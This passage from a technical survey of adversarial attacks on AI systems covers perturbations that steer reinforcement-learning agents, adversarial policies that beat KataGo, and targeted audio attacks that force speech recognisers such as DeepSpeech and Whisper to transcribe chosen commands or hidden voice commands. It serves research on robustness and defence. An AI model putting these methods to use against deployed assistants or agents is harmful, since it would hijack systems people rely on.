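Lin and colleagues' other method, the enchanting attack, chooses the agent's actions with a destination in mind. The attacker picks a target screen and tries to bring the agent to it H steps later:

1. A video prediction network, trained on recordings of the game, takes the current screens and a list of actions and predicts the screen that would follow.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target in ℓ2 distance. It samples new sequences that resemble those 400, and after five rounds it takes the best one as its plan.
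3. The attacker perturbs the current observation so that the agent takes the first action in the plan.
4. The game moves on to the next screen, and the attacker makes a new plan from there. One failed perturbation therefore doesn't ruin the attack.

Lin and colleagues generated targets with random play to avoid choosing convenient ones by hand. They saved a position, played H random actions from it and used the resulting screen as the target, then restored the position and attacked. They repeated this from ten points in the episode, with H between 1 and 120. For targets within 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q*bert.

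The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, which have several enemies that behave randomly. The video network predicted those games less accurately, so the plans were poor. The attacker's limited knowledge of the game held the attack back, and a norm budget does not measure that knowledge.

The 70% figure lacks a baseline, because Lin and colleagues do not report how often an undisturbed agent would have ended up equally close to the target. It may also be easier to steer a trained agent to a screen that random play can produce than to a disaster it has learned to avoid.

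### Imposing a different goal

*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gave the attacker its own reward function instead of a target state. This is more general, since a reward function can also specify a target state by giving reward only there. The paper's example is an attacker who perturbs a delivery vehicle's sensors to redirect it to the attacker's own property.

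Tretschk and colleagues place a second network, g, in front of the agent's Q-network, so that the pair computes Q(x + g(x)) and is itself a DQN. They freeze the agent's part and train g by ordinary reinforcement learning on the attacker's reward. Training needs gradients through the agent's network, but during play the attacker only has to run each observation through g, without planning or optimisation.

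In the experiment, eight Pong agents had learned to win. The attacker's reward instead gave one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's end line, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. Under attack, the agents scored about as well on this reward as agents trained for it from scratch.

Tretschk and colleagues set ε = 0.0001 but multiplied it by the 28,224 values in an observation, which allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2.8. Huang and colleagues' ℓ2 budget was 0.168 at ε = 0.001, so Tretschk and colleagues allowed a perturbation about 17 times as long despite using a smaller ε. A person can see the perturbation, although Tretschk and colleagues say it would not interfere with a human player.

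Tretschk and colleagues compared their trained network, g, with a simpler attacker adapted from Behzadan and Munir, in which a DQN selects a target action and FGSM is used to try to induce it. Against the five agents they had trained themselves, FGSM induced the target action 86% to 95% of the time, and the simpler attacker did about as well as g. g did clearly better only against three agents published by OpenAI, which had trained for longer and with a different exploration schedule, and on which FGSM succeeded just 49% to 61% of the time.

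### Learning the strongest attack within a norm budget

An attacker can also use learning to find the most damaging perturbations within a given ε. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is itself a reinforcement learning problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) applies this idea by training an attacker to choose the perturbation in each state. It also introduces a defence, ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training such an attacker.

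An attacker is harder to train when it has more numbers to choose. A simulated robot may observe 11 or 17, but an Atari attacker has to choose 28,224 at every step. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found that an attacker trained to choose them all directly hardly lowered returns in Atari games. They noticed that a perturbation matters only through its effect on the agent's action probabilities, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. In their method, a "director" is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which way to shift those probabilities, and an "actor", an ordinary optimisation routine, finds the perturbation within ε that shifts them furthest in that direction. They proved that the best director yields the strongest possible attack if the actor solves its part exactly.

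The table gives average returns from their experiments. The Atari agents are DQNs, and a dash marks an attack that does not apply to continuous actions.

| Task | ε (ℓ∞) | No attack | Make the top action less likely | Learn perturbations directly | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | – | −660 | −356 |
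| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | – | −872 | −2,580 |

In Pong, the attack turned a perfect score into the worst possible one with changes of about a twentieth of a grey level, which rounding to whole grey levels would erase. Unlike the direct learner, the director and actor also need access to the agent's network.

Qiaoben and colleagues built an attack of similar strength by first training a separate "deceptive" policy to play the game for the lowest possible return, then perturbing the agent's observations so that it imitates that policy. The deceptive policy resembles the losing policy that Behzadan and Munir used, but here the agent under attack has finished learning. On Hopper, the agent's return fell from 3,290 to 112, compared with 637 under the directly learned attack. On Half Cheetah, the directly learned attack was stronger.

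Better attackers also exposed weak defences. Sun and colleagues tested an Ant agent trained with ATLA that scored 5,359 without an attack. It scored 3,765 under the kind of attacker it had trained against, but only 220 under the director and actor. Alternating the agent's training with that of the director and actor raised this worst score to 2,986.

### Attackers that only act

All the attackers described so far modify the agent's input directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that real attackers usually cannot do this. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The attacker in their paper instead controls the other player in a two-player game and influences the victim's observations only through that player's actions.

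The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself or of past opponents. Since the victim's policy no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment:

T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state when both players act, a is the attacker's action and a_v is the victim's. The attacker is left with an ordinary one-player reinforcement learning problem. It can solve this by playing many games, without access to the victim's weights or gradients. Gleave and colleagues trained attackers for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

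In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The trained attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, typical value in place of its opponent's position. The runner then beat the attacker 99% of the time, although its losses to a normal blocker rose from 47% to 78% of games. So the attacker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games.

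The attack did not always work. In a sumo game where falling means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker did worse than normal opponents. It also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing fewer numbers about its opponent (15 instead of 24), which is in line with findings on image classifiers. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

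Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the first had. It used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner, which would work even on a runner with no strange blind spot.

### What limits an attacker in Go

The agents that Gleave and colleagues attacked were clumsy by human standards. Lin and colleagues had suggested that stronger agents might be more robust, because their A3C agents resisted attacks better than DQNs in most games. Go was a harder test because the best Go programs play far above human level.

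One attack on Go programs keeps the form x + δ. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) lets the attacker add one or two "meaningless" stones that do not affect the outcome. This sets an ℓ0 budget and explicitly requires the right answer to stay the same. Two such stones changed the preferred move of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time against the programs' neural networks, and over 58% when the programs also searched ahead with 50 simulations.

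Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) objected in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an attacker able to place stones for the opponent could simply make the opponent resign. Their attacker can only place its own stones or pass, like any player. It trains on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looks ahead, it queries KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it has no access to the network's weights.

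The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. A new attacker, trained against the patched program, exploited a deeper fault. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

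This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. It won 72% when KataGo searched ten million. The attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time.

A norm budget is hard to apply in these games because it measures distance from an original input, and when a robot lies down there is no undisturbed version of the scene to measure from. A cap on how far the attacker moves would rule out normal blockers before one lying on the ground, because normal blockers run and kick. In Go, a legal move adds one stone whether it decides the game or does nothing, so the size of the change doesn't reflect its effect. Limiting the attack rate doesn't help either, because the attacker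 takes every one of its turns.

Some other limit is still necessary, or training a better Go program would count as an attack. Wang and colleagues require that the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo beat human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. They also track the compute used to train the attacker, which they estimate at about 14% of that used to train KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, defined a program's robustness as the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats it at a chosen rate, without using more computation per move than the program does. Experiments can only put an upper bound on this number, because an attack that needs less computation may always exist. The number also depends on the attacker's access, since someone who has the program's weights can copy it and win half the games without any training.

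Tseng and colleagues used this measure on three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to a small share of its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer.

| Program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as share of the program's |
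|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, attacked by a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% for the original attack is based on a later estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The 467% mostly reflects how briefly the transformer had trained, rather than strong protection. Adapting the old attacker to the transformer took less additional compute than training the transformer had. Each defence made attacks harder, and the original ring attacker rarely beat any of the three defended programs. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which, according to Tseng and colleagues, reduced but did not remove the weakness on ring positions.

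Tseng and colleagues also define robustness by comparison with people. A program is robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over and reliably do much better. This test again uses a human judge, but the judge plays the position instead of trying to notice a change. None of the defended programs passed, because an amateur can see that the ring is in danger and save it.

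For some systems that play games, the rules can determine both what an attacker may do and whether the attack succeeds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate sequences of game moves. The attacker may play only legal moves and succeeds when the model replies with an illegal one. One version of the attack tries each legal move and picks the one after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply.

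## Forcing a speech recogniser to output a chosen sentence

An attacker can perturb an original recording x, as with an image, but a speech recogniser has far more possible outputs than an image classifier. A typical ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 labels, whereas a recogniser that writes with 26 letters and a space can produce 27²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, different strings of 20 characters.

Untargeted and targeted attacks differ much more in speech than in images. An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser gets even one word wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. They tried to produce one particular sentence, and counted an attack as successful only if every character matched.

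### Raising the word error rate

Speech researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate, the smallest number of words one must substitute, delete or insert to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "open the door" and the recogniser writes "open a door", the rate is one third. The rate can exceed 100% if the output has many extra words.

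An attacker can't follow the gradient of this rate, because it stays constant under most tiny changes to the audio and then jumps when a word changes. Earlier attacks used the model's training loss instead. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a substitute that stays closer to the word error rate:

Houdini loss = P(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) · WER(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct transcript, ŷ is the model's prediction, g is the model's score for a transcript, and γ is drawn from the standard normal distribution. Suppose ŷ has a word error rate of 0.5. If the two transcripts have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If ŷ scores 2 higher than y, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.49. The probability changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can compute a gradient, and the loss approaches the true word error rate as the score of ŷ rises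 further above that of y.

Cisse and colleagues tested this on 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English speech read aloud. Their recogniser had a word error rate of 12% on the unaltered recordings.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Word error rate, using the training loss | Word error rate, using Houdini | Character error rate, using Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 6.5% |
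| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 12% |

One wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so the word error rate could reach 96.1% while the character error rate was 12%. The typical result was garbled text, such as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir" for a phrase about Saint Francis Xavier.

Cisse and colleagues asked about 100 people to tell attacked recordings from the originals. The listeners were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used ε = 0.05, so it doesn't show that the more damaging perturbations were inaudible. The researchers also played attacked clips to a phone running Google Voice, which made many more mistakes on them than on the originals.

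Cisse and colleagues concluded that forcing a chosen output was much harder with speech recognisers than with the vision systems they had tried. When the target sentence sounded very different from the recording, the recogniser usually produced a transcript that was wrong but did not resemble the target. Similar-sounding targets gave closer but still inexact results. For example, an attack aiming for "a green thank saint frenzier" produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

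### How a recogniser scores a sentence

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that divides each second of audio into 50 frames. An alignment assigns one symbol (a letter, the space or the blank) to each frame. The decoder merges consecutive repeats of a symbol and then removes the blanks, so "aab__b" becomes "abb", where the underscore is the blank. The blanks prevent the two b's from being merged, and a word such as "hello" needs at least one blank between its l's for the same reason.

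Several alignments can produce the same phrase. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all its alignments. Take a recording of two frames, in each of which the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4:

| Alignment | Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | a |
| a _ | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
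| _ a | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| _ _ | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | (nothing) |

The phrase "a" has a probability of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. Its connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.84 ≈ 0.17.

Longer phrases have too many alignments to list. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, calculates that 100 frames and a 50-character phrase without double letters allow almost 10⁴⁰ of them. But when two partial alignments reach the same point in the phrase at the same frame, an algorithm can merge them and add their probabilities. This makes the loss and its gradient quick to compute.

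CTC loss lets developers train speech recognisers on transcripts that do not record when the speaker said each letter. An attacker can therefore use it without specifying when each letter of the target sentence should occur. The attacker replaces the correct transcript with the target sentence and changes the audio to reduce the loss.

The recogniser still has to choose a phrase from these probabilities, and how it chooses matters for the attack. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame. If we swap the two probabilities in the example, so that "a" has 0.4 and the blank 0.6, greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing, even though the empty phrase has a probability of only 0.36 and "a" has 0.64. Beam search keeps several candidate phrases as it moves through the frames and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each, so it would find "a". It can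 still miss the most probable phrase in a long recording, because it keeps only a limited number of candidates.

### Decibels as a norm

Carlini and Wagner followed the image researchers in measuring the largest single change, but expressed it in decibels:

dB(x) = max over i of 20 · log₁₀ |xᵢ|

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so the result is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the recording's peak amplitude, expressed in decibels. Every 20 dB is a factor of 10. A perturbation at −31 dB changes each sample by at most 10^(−31/20) ≈ 2.8% of the peak, and one at −38 dB by at most 1.3%. If the loudest sample has the value 10,000, these limits are 282 and 126.

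This measure depends on the original recording, unlike the fixed ε used for images. A single loud bang in the recording lowers the measured relative loudness of the added noise throughout, even in the pauses, where a listener would hear it most easily. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that the measure might be imperfect but argued that listeners would not notice a small enough perturbation.

### Searching for a quiet perturbation

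Ideally, the attacker would minimise dBₓ(δ) subject to the recogniser outputting the target t. Gradient descent handles this badly, for two reasons. The transcript changes in jumps, and minimising the largest sample tends to make the search oscillate, because the maximum depends on only one sample at a time. Carlini and Wagner solved an easier problem repeatedly:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

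The first term keeps the total energy of the perturbation low, the second pulls the transcript towards the target, and c sets the balance between them. The constraint caps the loudness at τ. The search runs as follows:

1. Set τ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Follow the gradient until the recogniser outputs exactly t.
3. Lower τ and continue from the current perturbation.
4. Stop when the search can no longer reach the target under the cap, and keep the last perturbation that worked.

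The attack backpropagates from the loss through the network and the feature computation to the individual audio samples. In earlier work on hidden voice commands, researchers synthesised new sounds instead of altering a recording. They found the feature computation difficult to handle and built the audio one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner optimised the whole recording at once, for up to 5,000 steps.

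Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings, and randomly chose ten incorrect target transcripts for each, requiring only that the clip be long enough for the target. The attack succeeded for all 1,000 pairs, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. Cisse and colleagues had failed even though CTC loss was available to them too, so the attack probably succeeded because of its long search under a shrinking cap on distortion. But the two teams attacked different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

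Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. In their abstract, they describe the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original, which fits this figure if one squares the amplitudes to get power (0.028² ≈ 0.0008). For 95% of the examples, the distortion lay between −45 and −15 dB, or 0.6% to 18% of the peak. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted attacks.

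Each extra character in the target sentence made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, so 20 more characters made it about a quarter larger. Longer recordings seemed easier to attack, which roughly offset this, although Carlini and Wagner could not establish the effect with statistical confidence.

### A quieter attack on greedy decoding

CTC loss keeps rewarding the attacker for characters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser outputs "ABCX", lowering the loss also makes the A more strongly an A, which uses up some of the perturbation for nothing. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a loss that drops to zero in each frame as soon as the wanted symbol is in the lead:

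ℓᵢ = max(highest probability of any other symbol − probability of the wanted symbol, 0)

(They print the two probabilities in the opposite order, which contradicts their explanation.)

This loss needs to know which symbol to aim for in each frame. The attack gets this from the first method, by running it to completion and reading off the most probable symbol in every frame of the result. It then fixes that alignment, starts from the perturbation it has already found and minimises

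‖δ‖₂² + Σ cᵢ · ℓᵢ subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Each frame has its own weight cᵢ because some characters are harder to induce than others. A single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest character, making it larger than necessary for the rest.

Mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, so the perturbation's peak was less than half as large. The gain was smaller than in Carlini and Wagner's earlier work on images, where the choice of loss could change the distortion by a factor of three or more.

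The improvement only works reliably against greedy decoding. In the two-frame example, if the attacker wants the recogniser to output nothing and each frame gives 0.6 to the blank and 0.4 to "a", the new loss is already zero and greedy decoding outputs nothing. Beam search adds up the probabilities of the three alignments that give "a", and so outputs "a". In the experiments, beam search often produced a transcript closer to the target than to the original, but not an exact match. The 100% success at −31 dB and the quieter −38 dB therefore come from two different attacks.

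Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, also got 100% success against DeepSpeech with greedy decoding. They made it transcribe 100 LibriSpeech recordings as "open the door", a much narrower test than using 1,000 pairs of clips and random targets.

### Fast text, music and silence

Carlini and Wagner also tried three variants, which show how much the difficulty depends on the target and the original sound.

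| Attack | Mean distortion | Share of peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen sentence, fixed alignment, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Chosen sentence, starting from music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 per second, roughly three times the rate of ordinary speech. At this speed the only possible alignment is the phrase itself, so the attacker can use the second loss from the start. A phrase with double letters can't reach the full rate because it needs blanks between them.

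The music attack started from five-second clips of classical music without speech and ran the search for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. To make the recogniser transcribe a clip as silence, the attacker makes either the blank or the space the most probable symbol in every frame.

Making the recogniser output silence took by far the least noise. Carlini and Wagner suggest this helps explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, and the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones until the rest nearly matches the target, whereas with a short recording the attacker has to create new characters.

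FGSM, a one-step attack developed for images, could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a recording but could not make it output a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner compared the FGSM direction with the direction of a perturbation they already knew would work. Moving in the FGSM direction reduced the loss faster at first but soon stopped helping. They attributed this to the feature computation and the recurrent network's many steps, which make the output far from linear in the audio. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples therefore does not apply to targeted attacks on speech.

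### What the attacker needs

The attack is white-box. Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics card. Generating ten at once reduced the time to a few minutes each, plus some individual adjustment at the end.

Carlini and Wagner also assume that the altered file goes straight into the recogniser. Their examples stopped working when played through a speaker and recorded by a microphone, and even a little random noise added to the file could make them fail. The attacker can prepare for a known disturbance by including it in the optimisation, but this makes the perturbation louder. Resisting random noise at −30 dB made it about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude, and resisting MP3 compression made it about 15 dB louder, or between five and six times.

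An attacker who uploads a file to a transcription service or a content filter can meet the condition that the audio isn't played aloud, but one who wants to command a phone across a room can't.

### Forcing sentences on newer recognisers

Many newer recognisers do not use CTC. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the audio and the tokens before it. This removes the alignment problem, because the attacker can add up the loss for each token of the target.

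Olivier and Raj (*There is more than one kind of robustness*, 2022) found that the original attack did not work well on Whisper. The first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. They kept the shrinking cap, multiplying it by 0.7 each time the attack succeeded, up to eight times. They tried to make Whisper transcribe 17 LibriSpeech clips as "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

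They reported noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the ℓ2 norms of the recording and the perturbation instead of their peaks. A higher ratio means less noise, and at 40 dB the perturbation's norm is 1% of the recording's. The table gives the share of clips that the recogniser transcribed exactly as the chosen sentence, with the average ratio in brackets.

| Whisper model | Parameters | English-only version | Multilingual version |
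|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 94% (41 dB) | 82% (37 dB) |
| Base | 74 million | 100% (39 dB) | 77% (35 dB) |
| Small | 244 million | 82% (40 dB) | 53% (32 dB) |
| Medium | 769 million | 77% (41 dB) | 65% (30 dB) |
| Large | 1,550 million | – | 82% (27 dB) |

The multilingual models resisted somewhat better, but with 17 clips, the difference between 53% and 82% is only five clips. Olivier and Raj state that they counted only attacks with a ratio above 30 dB. The averages for the two largest multilingual models are below 30 dB (29.5 and 26.6 dB), so some of the attacks counted as successes must have been below the threshold.

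Attacking a single label was much easier. A multilingual Whisper model first classifies the language of the speech, and 30 gradient steps at 45 dB were often enough to make it misclassify the language, compared with up to 2,000 steps to force a chosen sentence. The transcript was then a mostly nonsensical mixture of two languages, and the word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian.

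Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on Conformer-CTC, a newer NVIDIA recogniser that still uses CTC. They tried to turn one short spoken command into another, such as "play music" into "open the door". The recogniser output the exact target command in 44% of 90 trials, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB. Mixing in a recording of the target command at increasing volume succeeded in 62%, although anyone would hear the added recording. The paper used Carlini and Wagner's attack only as a baseline for a different attack, and more careful tuning might raise the 44%.

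Fang and colleagues' attack starts with a recording of two people speaking at once and makes the recogniser transcribe only one of them. It succeeded in every trial on four NVIDIA recognisers, with an average ratio of 32 dB. This is easier than forcing a sentence that isn't in the recording, because the attacker only has to suppress the other voice. The results agree with Carlini and Wagner's finding that little noise is needed to make a recogniser transcribe speech as silence. About half of the adversarial examples made for Conformer-CTC also worked on Whisper and on Microsoft's Azure service.

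Making these attacks work when the audio is played aloud remains difficult. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) got the exact target in at most four of ten playbacks, with noise that people could still hear.

Carlini and Wagner asked whether one perturbation could work on any recording. *Muting Whisper* (2024) achieves this for suppressing the transcript, using a single sound segment that makes Whisper produce its end-of-transcript marker too early. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that, with the smaller Whisper models, an attacker can make the segment less audible while keeping most of its effect.

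### From chosen sentences back to errors

In 2026, much of the work on newer recognisers returned to raising the word error rate. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computed several kinds of perturbation using the ordinary small Whisper model, then tested them on that model and on adversarially trained versions. Projected gradient descent raised the ordinary model's word error rate from 4.75% to 61%, but the adversarially trained versions stayed between 8% and 10%. With the muting segment, the word error rate was 99.5% on the ordinary model but about 6% on the adversarially trained versions, hardly worse than on clean speech.

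These defences may be weaker than they look, because Liao and colleagues did not compute the perturbations on the retrained models. They also built an attack that changes an intermediate representation of the speech and synthesises new audio from it, instead of adding a small δ to the waveform. This attack still produced word error rates of 67% to 71% on the retrained models.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked newer systems without access to their parameters. They optimised each perturbation to disrupt several open speech models and relied on it to transfer to the target systems. On one set of English recordings, the word error rate rose from 2.2% to 46% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and from 2.4% to 27% for Qwen3-ASR. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 16 dB, which made the audio far noisier than in most of the successful attacks on Whisper.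 Neither they nor Liao and colleagues tried to produce a chosen sentence, so their results do not show whether an attacker could make these systems output one.

When the target is a live speaker, an attack that optimises over the whole recording can only start once the person has finished talking. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the next words from what the speaker had already said, and trained a network to turn that prediction and the earlier audio into noise for the following three seconds. This attack, too, causes errors in the transcript but does not make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. Computing the noise took 0.6 seconds on average. In the best case, which assumed no delay, the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2% to 36% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

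## Measuring what a human listener notices

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers tried four ways of hiding a voice command from a phone's owner. They made the command sound like noise, embedded it in a song, masked it with a louder sound, or played it at frequencies humans cannot hear. The owner may still hear a sound, as long as they do not notice the command in it. Each method calls for a different test with listeners.

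### Heard but not understood

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues looked for sounds that a recogniser transcribes as a command but that people would not recognise as speech. An image attack is meant to change the model's answer but not a person's, and this attack is meant to do the reverse. A small perturbation would not work, because people would still understand the words.

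The black-box version of the attack is a loop:

1. The attacker generates a spoken command and converts it into the features that speech recognisers commonly compute for each frame.
2. The attacker converts the features back into audio, which also adds noise. Many different sounds share the same features, so the new audio lacks details that people rely on and the recogniser ignores.
3. The recogniser transcribes the result. If it gets the command wrong, the attacker adjusts the conversion to keep more detail and tries again.
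4. If the recogniser gets it right, the attacker listens. If the words are still intelligible, the attacker keeps less detail and tries again.

Carlini and colleagues played the resulting audio to two phones running Google's recogniser, with background noise and the loudspeakers about three metres away. They also paid online workers to transcribe it, with a bonus for correct answers, and counted a transcript as correct if it meant the same as the command.

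| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

"Call 911" failed at step 4. The researchers had listened to the clip and wrongly judged it unintelligible. They suggest that Americans may pick out the phrase easily because it is so familiar, and that an attacker should let outside listeners choose the clip.

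The white-box attack in "Hidden Voice Commands" was much harder for people to understand. It targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser that doesn't use a neural network. The attack gave each speech sound about four frames, where a human speaker might take a dozen. Such short sounds are far harder for people to recognise than for Sphinx. The attack also played each piece of audio through a loudspeaker, recorded it and corrected the errors, which took 32 hours for one command. Sphinx then recognised the command in 82 of 100 playbacks from half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcripts had the right meaning.

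Everyone in that test knew there was something to decode, but a phone's owner would not know this. Carlini and colleagues therefore ran another test with the obfuscated command placed between two normally spoken phrases. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) presented a much faster way to produce such sounds. One of its methods cuts a recording into windows as short as a millisecond and reverses each one. Reversal does not change how strong each frequency is within a window, which is what many recognisers measure, but it makes the sound jagged and hard for people to follow. The attacks worked on 12 speech and speaker recognition systems, and finding a working clip for the commercial ones took fewer than ten queries.

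Abdullah and colleagues declined to run a listening test. They argued that online studies cannot control for listeners' age, first language, hearing or equipment, and that no accepted measure of unintelligibility exists. They also rejected the ℓ2 norm as a measure of distortion in audio and relied on published research about hearing instead. These are fair objections, but an attacker can't use that research to determine whether people will understand a particular clip. They suggest that the attacker listen to about ten candidates and pick the worst-sounding one, which is the same kind of judgement that went wrong with "Call 911".

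### Heard as a song

*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid commands in music that people would play willingly. The attack again uses the form x + δ, where x is a song and δ is a change capped at a fixed size for each audio sample. It targeted Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that assigns each frame of audio to part of a speech sound. Yuan and colleagues recorded the sequence Kaldi assigned to a spoken command, then altered the song until Kaldi's output for it matched that sequence.

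CommanderSong put 12 voice commands into 26 songs. It added random noise during the optimisation of some clips so that they would work when played over the air. An iPhone 1.5 metres away recorded these clips, and its recordings were passed to the speech recogniser Kaldi. In a survey, 204 people listened to the altered songs.

| | Fed in as a file | Played through the air |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the command recognised | 100% | 60–96%, depending on the loudspeaker |
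| Power of the perturbation, compared with the song | 1–4% | 68–74% |
| Listeners who heard something abnormal | 15–28%, depending on the genre | 65% |
| Listeners who identified the command | none | none |

Yuan and colleagues had inferred from the low noise power that listeners would not notice the changes in the first set, but up to 28% noticed something. With the louder versions, 40% blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only 2% thought the noise came from the song itself. The attack could therefore succeed even when it was plainly audible, because people had an innocent explanation for the noise.

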